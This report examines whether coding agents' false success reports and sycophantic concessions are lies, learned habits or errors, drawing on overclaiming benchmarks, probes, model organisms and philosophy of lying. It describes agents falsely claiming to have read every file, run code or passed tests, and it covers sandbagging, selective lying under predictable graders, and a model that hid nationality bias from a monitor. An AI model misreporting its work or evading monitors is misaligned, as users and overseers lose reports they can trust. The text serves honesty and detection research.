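# Habitual False Reports by Language Models: Whether They Are Lies and Whether Lie Detectors Can See Them

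## What a habitual false report is

A habitual false report is a false statement that a speaker makes as a learned response to a situation, without consulting what it knows about the matter. This report is about such statements by language models, which are programs that have learned, from large amounts of text and from further training by reward, to continue whatever text they receive. A language model that can open files, edit them and run commands can work as a coding agent. A user describes a job, and the agent works on it alone, then writes a short report of what it did. Some of those reports are false, and habit is one possible explanation. Whether a false report is a lie, and whether a lie detector built for language models could catch it, depends on what happened inside the model as it wrote the report.

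Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent edits some files and runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should. The last run fails. The agent does no further work but tells the user, "All tests pass."

False reports are common in real work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the 435 reports they checked. Another study of coding agents, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), records the outcome of the last test command and any claim of success in the agent's last three messages, which are the two things that conflict in the example. Neither measurement requires inferring the agent's state of mind. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM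 Agents*, call it overclaiming when an agent's closing message credits the agent with work it did not do or did not finish, although information the agent already had shows otherwise. They state that this definition "requires no inference about intent". This is a sensible way to count false reports, but it doesn't identify their cause. There is good evidence that agents report falsely, but the claim that any given false report comes from habit is a hypothesis about the model's inner workings and needs a different kind of evidence.

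### Four explanations of one sentence

The agent may know that the tests failed and say they passed. That would be a knowing lie, a statement the speaker believes to be false when making it. On this account, the failure affects what the agent writes, since the agent is trying to cover it up, perhaps because a user who hears of it will not accept the work.

The sentence may instead be a habitual false report. Coding jobs usually end with a line like this one, and if training rewarded such endings, the agent may produce the line because it has reached the end of a job, without consulting the record of the failed run a little further up. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a similar case in animals. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, its owner lets it out, and it plays in the garden. The owner falsely believes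 that the dog needed the toilet, but the dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. The paper calls this conditioned deception, and its other examples include an opossum that plays dead and a model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It contrasts these cases with a poker player's bluff, which the player makes because of what he expects his opponent to think.

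One proposed way to tell a habit from a bluff is to watch whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. Continued whining would suggest conditioning. The equivalent test for the coding agent would be whether it still writes "All tests pass" to a user who obviously has the test log open. Swapping the failed run for a passing one would help little, because an agent that lies and an agent that reports out of habit would both write "All tests pass" in either case.

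Another case is distorted belief, in which training produces a false belief that the model reports sincerely. For example, the one remaining failure may have been there before the agent began, and training may have taught the agent to count such a run as a pass. Its report would then be false but honest. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility for any model trained to answer wrongly on a cue, because training might lead it to believe that the cue changes which answer is "right". *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the same point about a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned only a link between question and answer, "a conditioned reflex".

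Last, the agent may never have had the information. The software around an agent can truncate long output, and agents also shorten output themselves. Yang and colleagues describe a session in which an agent filtered a code checker's output to keep only lines containing the word "Checked". It saw "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the checker can print the same summary line when there are errors to report. An agent can also hand work to subagents and pass on what they report. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

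An agent may be only partly ignorant, though, or not ignorant at all. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counts runs in which the agent claims that the tests pass without having run any. Such an agent does not know how the tests would come out, but its command log shows that it didn't run them. In other runs, the agent has the information, so ignorance can't explain a false report. In at least 43 of 300 runs that *BOBA* counts as misses, a test that went on to fail in grading had already appeared by name when the agent ran the tests itself, and the agent was still describing that test as failing when it last mentioned it.

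### Stored and active belief

The difference between a knowing lie and a habitual false report is easier to see in a person. A woman with a bad back passes a colleague in a corridor. He asks how she is, and she answers "Fine." Ten minutes earlier she was telling her doctor that the pain keeps her awake, and she would have told her colleague too if he had asked about her back. She clearly believes that she is not fine, but it is much less clear that this belief influenced her answer.

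A stored belief is one that the speaker would express or act on in some suitable context, whether or not it is in use now. An active belief is represented or in use while the speaker is producing the statement. Philosophers call these dispositional and occurrent belief, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also calls the stored kind "standing". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous but rarely thinks about it. He holds the belief occurrently when he does, and only dispositionally the rest of the time. A common picture treats memory as a warehouse, where a belief is stored until it is retrieved for use in reasoning or planning.

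The woman in the corridor has a stored contrary belief, meaning a stored belief that what she is saying is false. If she had paused, thought of the pain and decided that her colleague did not want to hear about it, that belief would also have been active, but he would have heard the same word.

The coding agent has the stored belief that the tests failed if it would answer no when asked "Did the last run pass?" or would go back unprompted to repair the failing test. The belief is active only if the failure is represented in the model's computation, or used there, while the model is producing "All tests pass." The computation might contain some trace of the failed run that has no effect on the sentence, so the failure could be represented without being used.

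The same encyclopedia entry notes that writers widely use the distinction between stored and active belief but rarely treat it in detail. It adds that on a strict dispositional theory, where believing something just is having certain dispositions, there may be no active beliefs, only passing thoughts that show the dispositions at work. Smith and colleagues take a pragmatic view of models, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. This works well enough for stored belief but is less helpful for determining what was active during a particular sentence. Smith and colleagues encounter this difficulty with Google's Gemini models, which will often play a part in a far-fetched scenario and then call the scenario unrealistic when someone asks. They leave open whether the model believed it was unrealistic before anyone asked.

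### Probes, follow-up questions and model organisms

Much research on lie detection for language models relies on a few techniques for inferring what a model believes, beyond reading what it wrote.

A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes at each layer for each word or piece of a word. Researchers collect these lists while the model makes honest statements and while it makes dishonest ones, then fit a simple rule that separates the two sets. In the simplest case the rule is a weighted sum, $s = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ a list of learned weights and $b$ a constant. A high $s$ counts as a sign of dishonesty. One probe that Cooney and colleagues tested was trained on short factual statements, each following an instruction to be honest or to deceive. It averages the score over a whole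 message and flags the message if the average is above a threshold, which they set so that only 1% of ordinary answers would be flagged. In the running example, the probe would score the activations for "All tests pass." The probe detects whatever distinguished the two training sets, which may or may not be a belief.

Researchers can also ask the model a follow-up question after it makes the statement. The simplest approach is to ask "did you lie?" and read the reply. Since a model that lied once can lie again, researchers also use evidence other than the reply itself. Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the point where the model answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?" Their training examples included models instructed to lie and then either confess or double down. They also took a method from earlier work, in which researchers ask 50 yes-or-no questions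 unrelated to the statement and look for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no. The drawback of all such questions for studying habitual false reports is that the question itself may prompt the model to consult the failed test run, which it did not do when it made the statement. A truthful "yes, the tests failed" is therefore good evidence that the model had stored the belief that the tests failed, but weaker evidence that this belief was active when it made the statement.

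A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to show some behaviour in order to study it. Cooney and colleagues built 13. For each type, they wrote an instruction describing a hidden behaviour, collected the model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that instruction, had a second model tidy the answers, and then trained the model on them without the instruction. One of these models treats every user as a woman. When a user asks it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine forms *allée* and *contente*, but when the user asks directly whether it thinks they are male or female, it replies that it has no information. In its reasoning before that reply, it writes that it does know and should deny it.

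That much evidence of a contrary belief is unusual. Smith and colleagues point out that standard fine-tuning shapes what a model does, not what it believes, so a model organism that reliably produces falsehoods may be lying, may believe them, or may just be conditioned to produce them. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly contradicting. This matters for judging lie detectors, most of which did much worse on the new organisms than on models prompted to lie.

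### The traditional definition of lying

Philosophers do not agree on what a lie is, but most discussions start from one definition, which James Edwin Mahon gives in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). It sets four conditions for lying: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it to be true.

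A lie need not be false. Mahon cites a story by Sartre in which a prisoner, wanting to mislead his interrogators, tells them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner still lied, because he believed his statement was false. Conversely, a person who believes a false statement isn't lying when he makes it. So if the coding agent sincerely counts the failed run as a pass, or never saw the failure and believed the run had passed, its report that "All tests pass" is an error, not a lie.

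The condition about intention means that "Fine" may not be a lie. Mahon sets apart polite untruths, such as a servant's "Madam is not at home" to a visitor who understands that she does not wish to see him. The servant does not lie on the traditional definition, because nobody means the visitor to believe the words. Likewise, if everyone in the corridor understands "Fine" as a greeting, the woman with the bad back does not lie, whatever was active in her mind. A husband who tells his wife that an ugly dress looks good on her, and wants her to believe it, does lie, even though it is a white lie. No such convention covers the test report, because its reader wants to know about the tests and will probably act on the answer.

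Whether a language model intends anything is disputed, but some philosophers don't think lying requires an intention to deceive. A witness who gives false testimony out of fear, without caring whether anyone believes it, still seems to them to be lying. Cooney and colleagues don't require the intention either, and count any false statement the model believes to be false as a lie.

Every version close to the traditional definition keeps the condition "believed false", but it does not specify whether the belief must be active while the speaker is speaking or whether a stored belief is enough. Mahon lists rival definitions. One requires "conscious expression of other than what we believe", which suggests that the speaker must be aware of the mismatch. Others require only that the speaker not believe the statement true. None of them was written with a case like the coding agent's in mind.

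Lie-detection researchers have defined lying differently. Cooney and colleagues require that the model know it is lying in the context where it lies. They note that two earlier studies counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any context. An agent that writes "All tests pass" out of habit, but would have reported the failure correctly if asked, has lied by the looser standard but not by the stricter one.

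## False success reports and automatic agreement: what is observed and how training could produce them

Researchers have counted false reports in tests that give the agent no reason to lie, in logs of ordinary programming work, and in developers' pre-release checks of their models. Nearly all of these counts come from comparing what the agent wrote with a record of what it did. This comparison does not establish why the reports were false, although some details in the data fit one explanation better than another.

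### Claims to have read everything

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five jobs in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. One job is a security audit of a billing service with 100 code files, and another is to vet 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off. The agent is told to say how it scoped its review. Nothing in the instructions pressures it to lie or hide anything, and the user expresses no opinion that it could echo. Each of the eight proprietary models can take in any of the collections whole, so those agents had room to read everything.

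The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line found only in that file, which is a generous standard. Even so, the twelve models left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Another model compared each of these incomplete reviews with the list of untouched files and found that the agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them, did not mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file.

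Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material were about as likely to say they had reviewed everything as agents that had read almost all of it. This is what we would expect if agents write "I read everything" without checking the record of what they opened. But agents that knowingly cover up every shortfall would produce the same pattern.

The false claims also contain accurate details. In a review of a payments service, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read "all 221 modules / ~11.5k lines" and added that this was "not a sample". The service did have 221 files and 11,477 lines, but the agent had opened only 175 of the files. The claim was therefore not a stock phrase. If it came from habit, the habit was to fill in a template with the true size of the job without checking how much had been done. That seems plausible because a directory listing gives the total number of files, while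 the number opened has to be counted across many separate commands.

The habit is not universal, because the same models sometimes report the gaps in their work precisely. In one proof review, Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and that the main gap in its account was 113 proofs it had not read. The models can therefore check the record of their work in this setting, so inability is a poor explanation for the false claims.

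Some of the false claims about checking may be sincere errors. In a side test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a flawed step. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the flawed step in its correct form without mentioning the change. Its reports also stated that every step had a justification, when the flawed step was the only one that had none. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and described what it expected to find, but they call this an interpretation, not an established mechanism. If they are right, the model may have believed its own report.

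The researchers developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and are not estimates for agents' work in general.

### Success claims in ordinary programming

Yang and colleagues looked at real work instead. Their material comes from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between coding agents and developers who agreed to have them logged. To find clear cases, they looked for conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims, and 235 of them (69.3%) overstated the success of the work. The largest group, 110 claims, announced that something was complete when a required part was missing. Another 71 promised behaviour under conditions that the code did not handle,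 and 56 treated a real edit or a narrow check as proof that the whole thing worked. (Two claims fell into two groups.)

One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The user's request was about a contributor's separate copy of the project, but the agent had uploaded the work to the main repository and left the copy unchanged. Another agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real program, where it started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. A third agent reported that a service was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version.

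These look more like mistakes than lies. After the user objected, the first agent had to investigate to discover where its work had gone, so it probably did not believe its report was false when it made it. The 69.3% figure therefore should not be read as a share of lies, or of habits. Habit may still have played a part. The second agent had stored knowledge that it had used a stand-in, and could have said so if it had consulted that knowledge. A learned tendency to end a job with reassurance would explain why it claimed more than its evidence supported, but so would poor judgement about what the evidence proved.

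An agent that says "you're right" when challenged may be agreeing automatically, so its admission may not show that its earlier claim was false. Yang and colleagues started from such admissions, but two of them checked the claims against the work records. They left 56 of the initial 395 claims unclassified because the records were inconclusive. Their overall rate of 37.24% comes from a separate sample that did not depend on users objecting.

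They also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into checkable claims, compares each with the log of the preceding work, and returns a verdict with the evidence. They tested it on 2,356 claims they had labelled by hand. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.71%, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. FaithDetector doesn't examine the reporting agent's activations, so although it can catch knowing lies, habitual false reports and honest mistakes, it doesn't distinguish between them.

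### What developers and outside testers report

In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on abilities and safety test results, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In one of the card's tests, a model summarises a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog that reviewed the card, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, Fable 5 4.6% and Opus 4.8 3.7%.

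Fable 5 did far worse on OverclaimBench, where it explicitly claimed a complete review in 73.6% of the reviews it left incomplete. One of the many differences between the two tests may help explain this. Summarising a session requires a model to consult the session's record, whereas a model that has just finished a long review can write its closing report without going back over what it did. The habit hypothesis predicts more false reports in the second situation, but so does the simpler explanation that a failed test is easier to notice in a log than an unopened file is. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by asking the OverclaimBench agents to list the files they had opened and only then write their reports.

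Anthropic also described how Mythos 5 went wrong in the company's own daily use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, counts 886 real sessions and six recurring patterns of failure, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Presenting a guess as fact does not require believing that the guess is false.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for misleading statements in the final message of a coding task, including false claims that the model completed an action, checked something, or is still working in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the task requires a search tool that is unavailable, and the model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge the problem. Sol failed this test ten times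 as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage dishonesty, so these ratios do not describe ordinary use.

A lower rate also does not show what changed in the model. Astra may have learned to check the facts before reporting, or it may have learned a new response to the situations in such tests. Ryan Greenblatt, who has studied misbehaviour in OpenAI's agents, has a related worry. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes him as saying he does "not find it encouraging" when specific misbehaviours fall from a high rate to almost none between one model and the next.

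Outside testers had seen false reports of this kind before agents were in wide use. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which Smyth and colleagues cite as confirmation that models claim actions they never took. OpenAI's o3 told users that it had run code when it had no tool for doing so. It once said it had used its own laptop, and it often defended such claims when users questioned them. Transluce pointed out that o3 lost access to its earlier reasoning when a new message arrived, so it had no record of how it had reached an earlier answer if a user asked. That would explain some of the elaborate defences, but not the original claim to have run the code.

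The reasoning a model writes before it answers is the closest these studies come to evidence about its inner state. Halstead and Westover asked OpenAI's o3-mini to carry out code exactly as written and report the result, a task beyond its ability. They argue that with older models, researchers could not tell whether a false claim of success came from confusion, eagerness to please or deliberate deception. They often found an explicit intention to deceive in o3-mini's reasoning, and the false reports that follow such reasoning are good candidates for knowing lies. The absence of a stated intention is much weaker evidence that a false report was not a lie. It is also weaker evidence than it used to be, because OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

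*Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that researchers regularly found internal representations of rule-breaking and concealment active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. This evidence is about forbidden actions, but routine reports at the end of a job may work differently.

### Automatic agreement

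"You're right" can also be a habitual false report. The model has learned to concede when a user objects, so the cue is the objection rather than the end of a job. Researchers call the wider tendency sycophancy, which includes giving way on facts, flattering users and echoing their opinions.

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, asked three leading models of the time mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers to fit the objection in 58.19% of cases. They moved from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.66%. Only the second kind of change is false agreement, so the overall figure overstates the problem.

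*BrokenMath* (2025), by Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, tests for automatic agreement without needing a user to object to the model's answer. The researchers altered competition problems so that the statement to be proved was false, then asked models to prove it. GPT-5 did best of the models tested, but still accepted the false statement 29% of the time.

The right-to-wrong changes in *SycEval* come closer than most data to showing that a model has a stored contrary belief, since the model had given the correct answer one message earlier. But the first answer may have been a lucky guess, or the objection may have changed the model's mind, in which case its agreement was sincere. In *BrokenMath*, a model might not notice that the statement is false. Neither measurement establishes whether the correct answer was active when the model conceded. Studies of models' internal activity have begun to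 address this question.

### How reward could produce a habit

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model, and it may see only part of what the agent did.

An invented example shows how this could teach an agent to report success without consulting the result. Suppose that a true claim of success earns a reward of 1. The grader catches a false claim 20% of the time. A false claim that escapes earns 1, and one that is caught earns 0. An agent that reports failure earns 0.4, whatever happened. After a failure, then, claiming success earns on average

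$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8.$$

| What the agent reports | If the work succeeded | If the work failed |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 0.8 on average |
| Failure | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Claiming success earns a higher reward in both columns, so the agent would make the same report whether or not it checked how the work had turned out. If it fails on a quarter of its tasks, it averages 0.95 whether it always claims success or first checks the result and then chooses the report with the higher reward. If checking had any downside, such as a few more words of reasoning, the agent would do better not to check.

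Now suppose that the agent loses $c$, instead of earning 0, when the grader catches a false claim. Claiming success after a failure then earns $0.8 - 0.2c$ on average, which is less than the 0.4 for admitting failure if $c$ is greater than 2. With a penalty of 3, the false claim earns 0.2 on average. An agent that fails a quarter of the time then earns 0.85 by checking the result and reporting it truthfully, against 0.80 by always claiming success. A better grader could have a similar effect without any penalty, since admitting failure earns more on average if the grader catches more than 60% of false claims.

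Another option is to increase the reward for admitting failure, but if that reward were 0.9, an agent facing a hard task might do best to give up early and say so. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI tried to reduce o3's false claims by training it on tasks that no agent could complete and rewarding honest admissions of failure. An agent that gives up early on such a task doesn't lose a chance to succeed.

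The example assumes that the agent cannot tell which false claims the grader will catch. Suppose instead that the grader always notices one kind of failure, which makes up 20% of the total, and never notices the rest, so the overall detection rate is the same. An agent that consults the facts can now earn 0.4 by admitting each visible failure and 1 by claiming success on each hidden one, for an average of 0.88 per failure instead of 0.8. So a weak grader doesn't always favour habit. If its blind spots are predictable, it favours selective lying, in which the agent uses what it knows about the truth to decide when to report falsely.

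### Where the argument stops

The example describes the incentive for a report but does not settle what goes on inside the agent. An agent that knows its report is false and one that claims success out of habit write the same sentence and receive the same reward of 0.8, so training could produce either.

A model that has no incentive to consult a fact may still represent it. The model learns to understand test output in its initial training on a large body of text, and nothing in the example would make it unlearn this. A coding agent also needs the test result to decide whether to continue repairing the code, so it may have represented the failure several times before it writes its report. The reward argument makes it plausible that this representation has no influence on the report, but gives no reason to think that the representation is gone.

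It is also uncertain how well the example matches real training. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may give a lower rating to a report that discloses a gap than to one that claims completeness, but they did not test whether this causes overclaiming. They note that OpenAI attributes o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Yang and colleagues describe a model trained to simulate an agent's surroundings that learned to add assurances of success to its output. This raised its scores without making it more accurate. Empty reassurance doesn't fool every grader, though. In a test that Yang and colleagues also cite, a fixed, persuasive reply with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

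A habit could also form without the agent ever being rewarded for a false report. If the training tasks are easy enough that the agent always finishes them, "I have completed the task" is true every time. Smyth and colleagues point out that an agent that had learned to claim completion would behave identically throughout such training to one that had learned to complete the work. Their behavior would differ only later, on tasks so long or dull that finishing them took sustained effort. Grading could add to the problem because many systems give one score to a whole attempt, which reinforces every sentence in a successful one, including those that nobody checked.

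Models may learn to make false reports without being rewarded for them. People often write that they spent the weekend reading something, and a model that learned from their writing may say the same of documents it read in half a minute. Imitation explains this claim better than reward does, because the user would rather hear how long the reading really took, so the model would gain nothing by making it.

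### Training against a mistaken evaluator

In the summer of 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues ran "Tall Tales", an early experiment on false statements and flawed graders. They trained a judge model to score answers to questions about short passages, but reversed the correct labels for every question about fruit. The judge therefore approved false answers about fruit and true answers about most other things. They then trained other models, from small ones up to GPT-3.5, either on answers the judge approved or with the judge's score as a reward.

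The models learned to give false answers about fruit, the subject on which the judge was wrong, and the larger models were better at limiting their false answers to that subject. This is much like the selective behaviour in the example with predictable blind spots.

The researchers tested whether the models believed their answers by changing the passage and checking whether the answers changed. GPT-3.5 answered that apples have a lot of potassium when told they have little, and that they are a poor source when told they have a lot. The researchers classed a model as lying if its answer contradicted the original passage and then changed to contradict the new one. If the answer stayed the same regardless of the passage, they classed the model's belief as "unidentifiable from behavior".

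This test can expose only falsehoods that depend on the truth. A model has to use what the passage says to contradict it each time, so these answers were not habitual false reports. An agent that writes "All tests pass" after every job gives the same answer whatever the results, so the test gives no information about it. One of the trained models did behave this way, insisting that bananas were green whether the passage called them yellow or green. The researchers then asked it indirect questions about which fruit to choose for a picture. It suggested an apple over a banana for a child who loved yellow, as if bananas were not yellow, but it suggested the banana for an artist who wanted a splash of yellow in a still life.

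The researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 entirely on fruit questions with the faulty judge, and it answered truthfully only 14.83% of the time. Adding two worked examples with correct answers before each question, neither about fruit, raised the rate to 47.65%. GPT-3.5's rate rose less, from 13.32% to 26.55%. Two examples could hardly have taught the models all those facts, so the models must have kept much of their knowledge through the training.

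GPT-3.5 trained only on fruit questions also showed a form of automatic response when asked "Are you sure?" On every subject, it tended to reaffirm its false answers and retract its true ones. In one exchange, it correctly said that apples are round, then apologised for the confusion. The researchers took this as a sign that lying generalises, because the model had not been trained to answer "Are you sure?" The behaviour could equally be a learned preference for the false option, with no judgement about the particular case.

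They described the situation closest to a habitual false report as a topic for later work, but did not study it. In that situation, a statement is always true during training, so the model learns to make people believe it and might keep making it when it is false.

Later research studied ordinary judges instead of deliberately broken ones. Smyth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. Smyth and colleagues also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that a model which learned to exploit flawed scoring in coding tasks went on to misbehave more broadly. Standard safety training removed the misbehaviour in tests that resembled ordinary chat but not in tests of agents.

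Attempts to fix this have had mixed results. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after it had begun to reward admissions of failure, yet on OverclaimBench they claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6%. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a different approach, in which the model answers and then writes a separate confession about whether it followed its instructions. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases on average. However, the model may consult the facts only because it is asked to confess, as may happen with any follow-up question.

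## The view that it is not a lie unless the contrary belief is active

Suppose a man who moved in March orders a parcel by telephone in June. When the clerk asks for his address, he gives the old one. His statement is false, the clerk will act on it, and he knows where he lives, yet hardly anyone would say he lied. He has a stored belief that contradicts his answer, but it plays no part in what he says.

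This is the best everyday case for the strict view of habitual false reports, which holds that a speaker lies only if the belief that his statement is false is active while he makes it. On this view, an agent that writes "All tests pass" without consulting the failed run has said something false, as the man did, but has not lied.

### Why the belief should be present at the time

Cooney and colleagues require that a model know it is lying in the context where it lies, so that a detector can target the signal that goes with lying. If nothing in the activations behind a false sentence marks it as false, even a perfect probe cannot detect this, and calling the sentence a lie would unfairly lower the probe's score.

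They therefore recommend avoiding test cases where the lying may be reflexive and there is no reason to assume that even a capable model would know it was being deceptive. They suspect that most password-locked models, which do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password, are such cases. Taylor and colleagues (2025), who built some, wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", meaning underperforming on purpose. So when a probe detects no lie in such a model, the result may be correct.

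This is a good reason to choose some test cases over others, but a weaker argument about what a lie is. If a stored belief were enough for lying, there would be some lies that probes cannot detect.

A better argument is that the distinction helps predict what the speaker will do next. Cooney and colleagues point out that a single dangerous action can be hard to tell from a mistake that is unlikely to recur, whereas evidence that the model also held a harmful goal is a stronger sign that it will try again. Similarly, an agent that uses a false test report to cover up a failure might go on to delete the log or blame the testing software. An agent that reports out of habit will write the same line at the end of the next job, but has no reason to do anything else to protect it. The two agents need different responses, so it is useful to have a word that applies to only one of them.

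Smith and colleagues give a similar reason for concentrating on strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Developers can measure flattery in a chatbot's answers and train it to flatter less, but a model that was deceiving them strategically might recognise that it was being measured and behave well until the measurement was over.

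The view also has some support in philosophy. Andreas Stokke holds that a speaker is insincere if he consciously believes the opposite of what he says, even if his unconscious beliefs partly agree with his words. According to a review of his book (*Lying and Insincerity*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), he bases this on what we can hold a speaker responsible for, namely his conscious motives and explicit beliefs. This support is indirect, because Stokke discusses conflicts between conscious and unconscious beliefs, and the man on the telephone has no such conflict. He just didn't think of his new address. A belief can also be active in a model's computation without the model being conscious of anything. Unnsteinsson, in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, argues against Stokke's position that unconscious states can settle whether an utterance is sincere, though he calls this surprising.

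These reasons do not all require the same thing of an active belief. A detector might work with only a readable trace of the failed run, even if that trace has no effect on the sentence. Such a trace would be much less useful to someone who wants to predict the agent's next move or decide whether to hold it responsible. It also seems insufficient for the model to know it is lying, since a model could represent the run as failed without representing its own sentence as false.

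### Levels of deception

Smith and colleagues sort deception into levels, using a framework that Mitchell and Thompson introduced for animals in 1986. The lowest level is passive deception. A stick insect, for example, fools predators with its body shape and cannot stop doing so. The next level is conditioned deception, which includes the opossum and the whining dog. Mitchell and Thompson put innate and learned responses on separate levels, but Smith and colleagues merge them because language models have no obvious equivalent of the distinction between inherited and learned behavior. The highest level is tactical deception, such as the poker player's bluff.

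A coding agent could mislead its user at any of these levels:

| Level | Example | Equivalent in a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | A stick insect looks like a twig | The agent's fluent prose makes all its reports seem careful |
| Conditioned | An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened | The agent writes "All tests pass" because it has reached the end of a job |
| Tactical | A poker player bluffs so that an opponent will fold | The agent writes "All tests pass" so that the user won't open the log |

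A false report of success may have earned the agent a reward in training, whereas the man on the telephone gained nothing by giving his old address. This difference does not show that the agent knows what it is doing. Camouflage benefits the stick insect too, and it evolved without any insect having to believe anything.

Reward can even produce behaviour that looks cunning. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got the information past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities without knowing why. Smith and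 colleagues guess that it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but they say that finding out would take further investigation.

The levels sort behaviour by what it responds to, so they do not map neatly onto the question about belief. The dog may know that it does not need the toilet. Similarly, an agent could represent its sentence as false and write it anyway, only because jobs end with sentences like that and regardless of what the user will think. Cooney and colleagues would have to call that a lie, since the agent knows the sentence is false, but for Smith and colleagues it would still be conditioned deception. Showing that a report is conditioned rules out a bluff, but it rules out a lie only if the contrary belief was also inactive.

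### Belief and intent

A habitual false report fails two conditions of the traditional definition of lying. On the strict view, it fails the belief condition because the agent is not using its contrary belief when it writes the report. The agent also does not intend to be believed, since it would probably write the same line to a user who had already read the log.

Training may have given the habit an aim even if the agent has none, because it reinforced the sentences that graders believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition of lying as "behavior the function of which is to provide others with false information". A habit that developed because it convinced careless graders might have that function. But this definition also covers an opossum playing dead, so it doesn't pick out what people object to in liars.

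Some philosophers drop the condition that a liar must intend to deceive, which might seem to bring the habitual report closer to being a lie. In Thomas Carson's example, a student who cheated tells a dean that he did not. He doesn't intend the dean to believe him; he denies cheating because he knows that the dean punishes only students who confess. In Stokke's example, a witness in *The Godfather* denies in court that he ever knew a godfather, although he has already stated in writing that he did.

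Carson replaces the intention to deceive with a requirement that the speaker guarantee the truth of the statement. Stokke instead requires the speaker to propose that everyone in the conversation accept the statement. The test report could arguably meet either condition, since its reader will treat it as a guarantee and act on it. But both definitions keep the belief condition. The student knows that he cheated and the witness knows whom he knew, and presumably both have the truth in mind as they speak. Their cases show that a speaker can lie without hoping to convince anyone, but not whether a speaker can lie without thinking about the truth at all.

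Smith and colleagues face the same difficulty with models. They consider looking for any statement the model knows to be false, whether or not it means to deceive, because such statements would be easier to produce for testing than strategic deception. But training can hard-code false statements, so researchers would still have to establish what the model believed, even though they would no longer have to establish what it intended.

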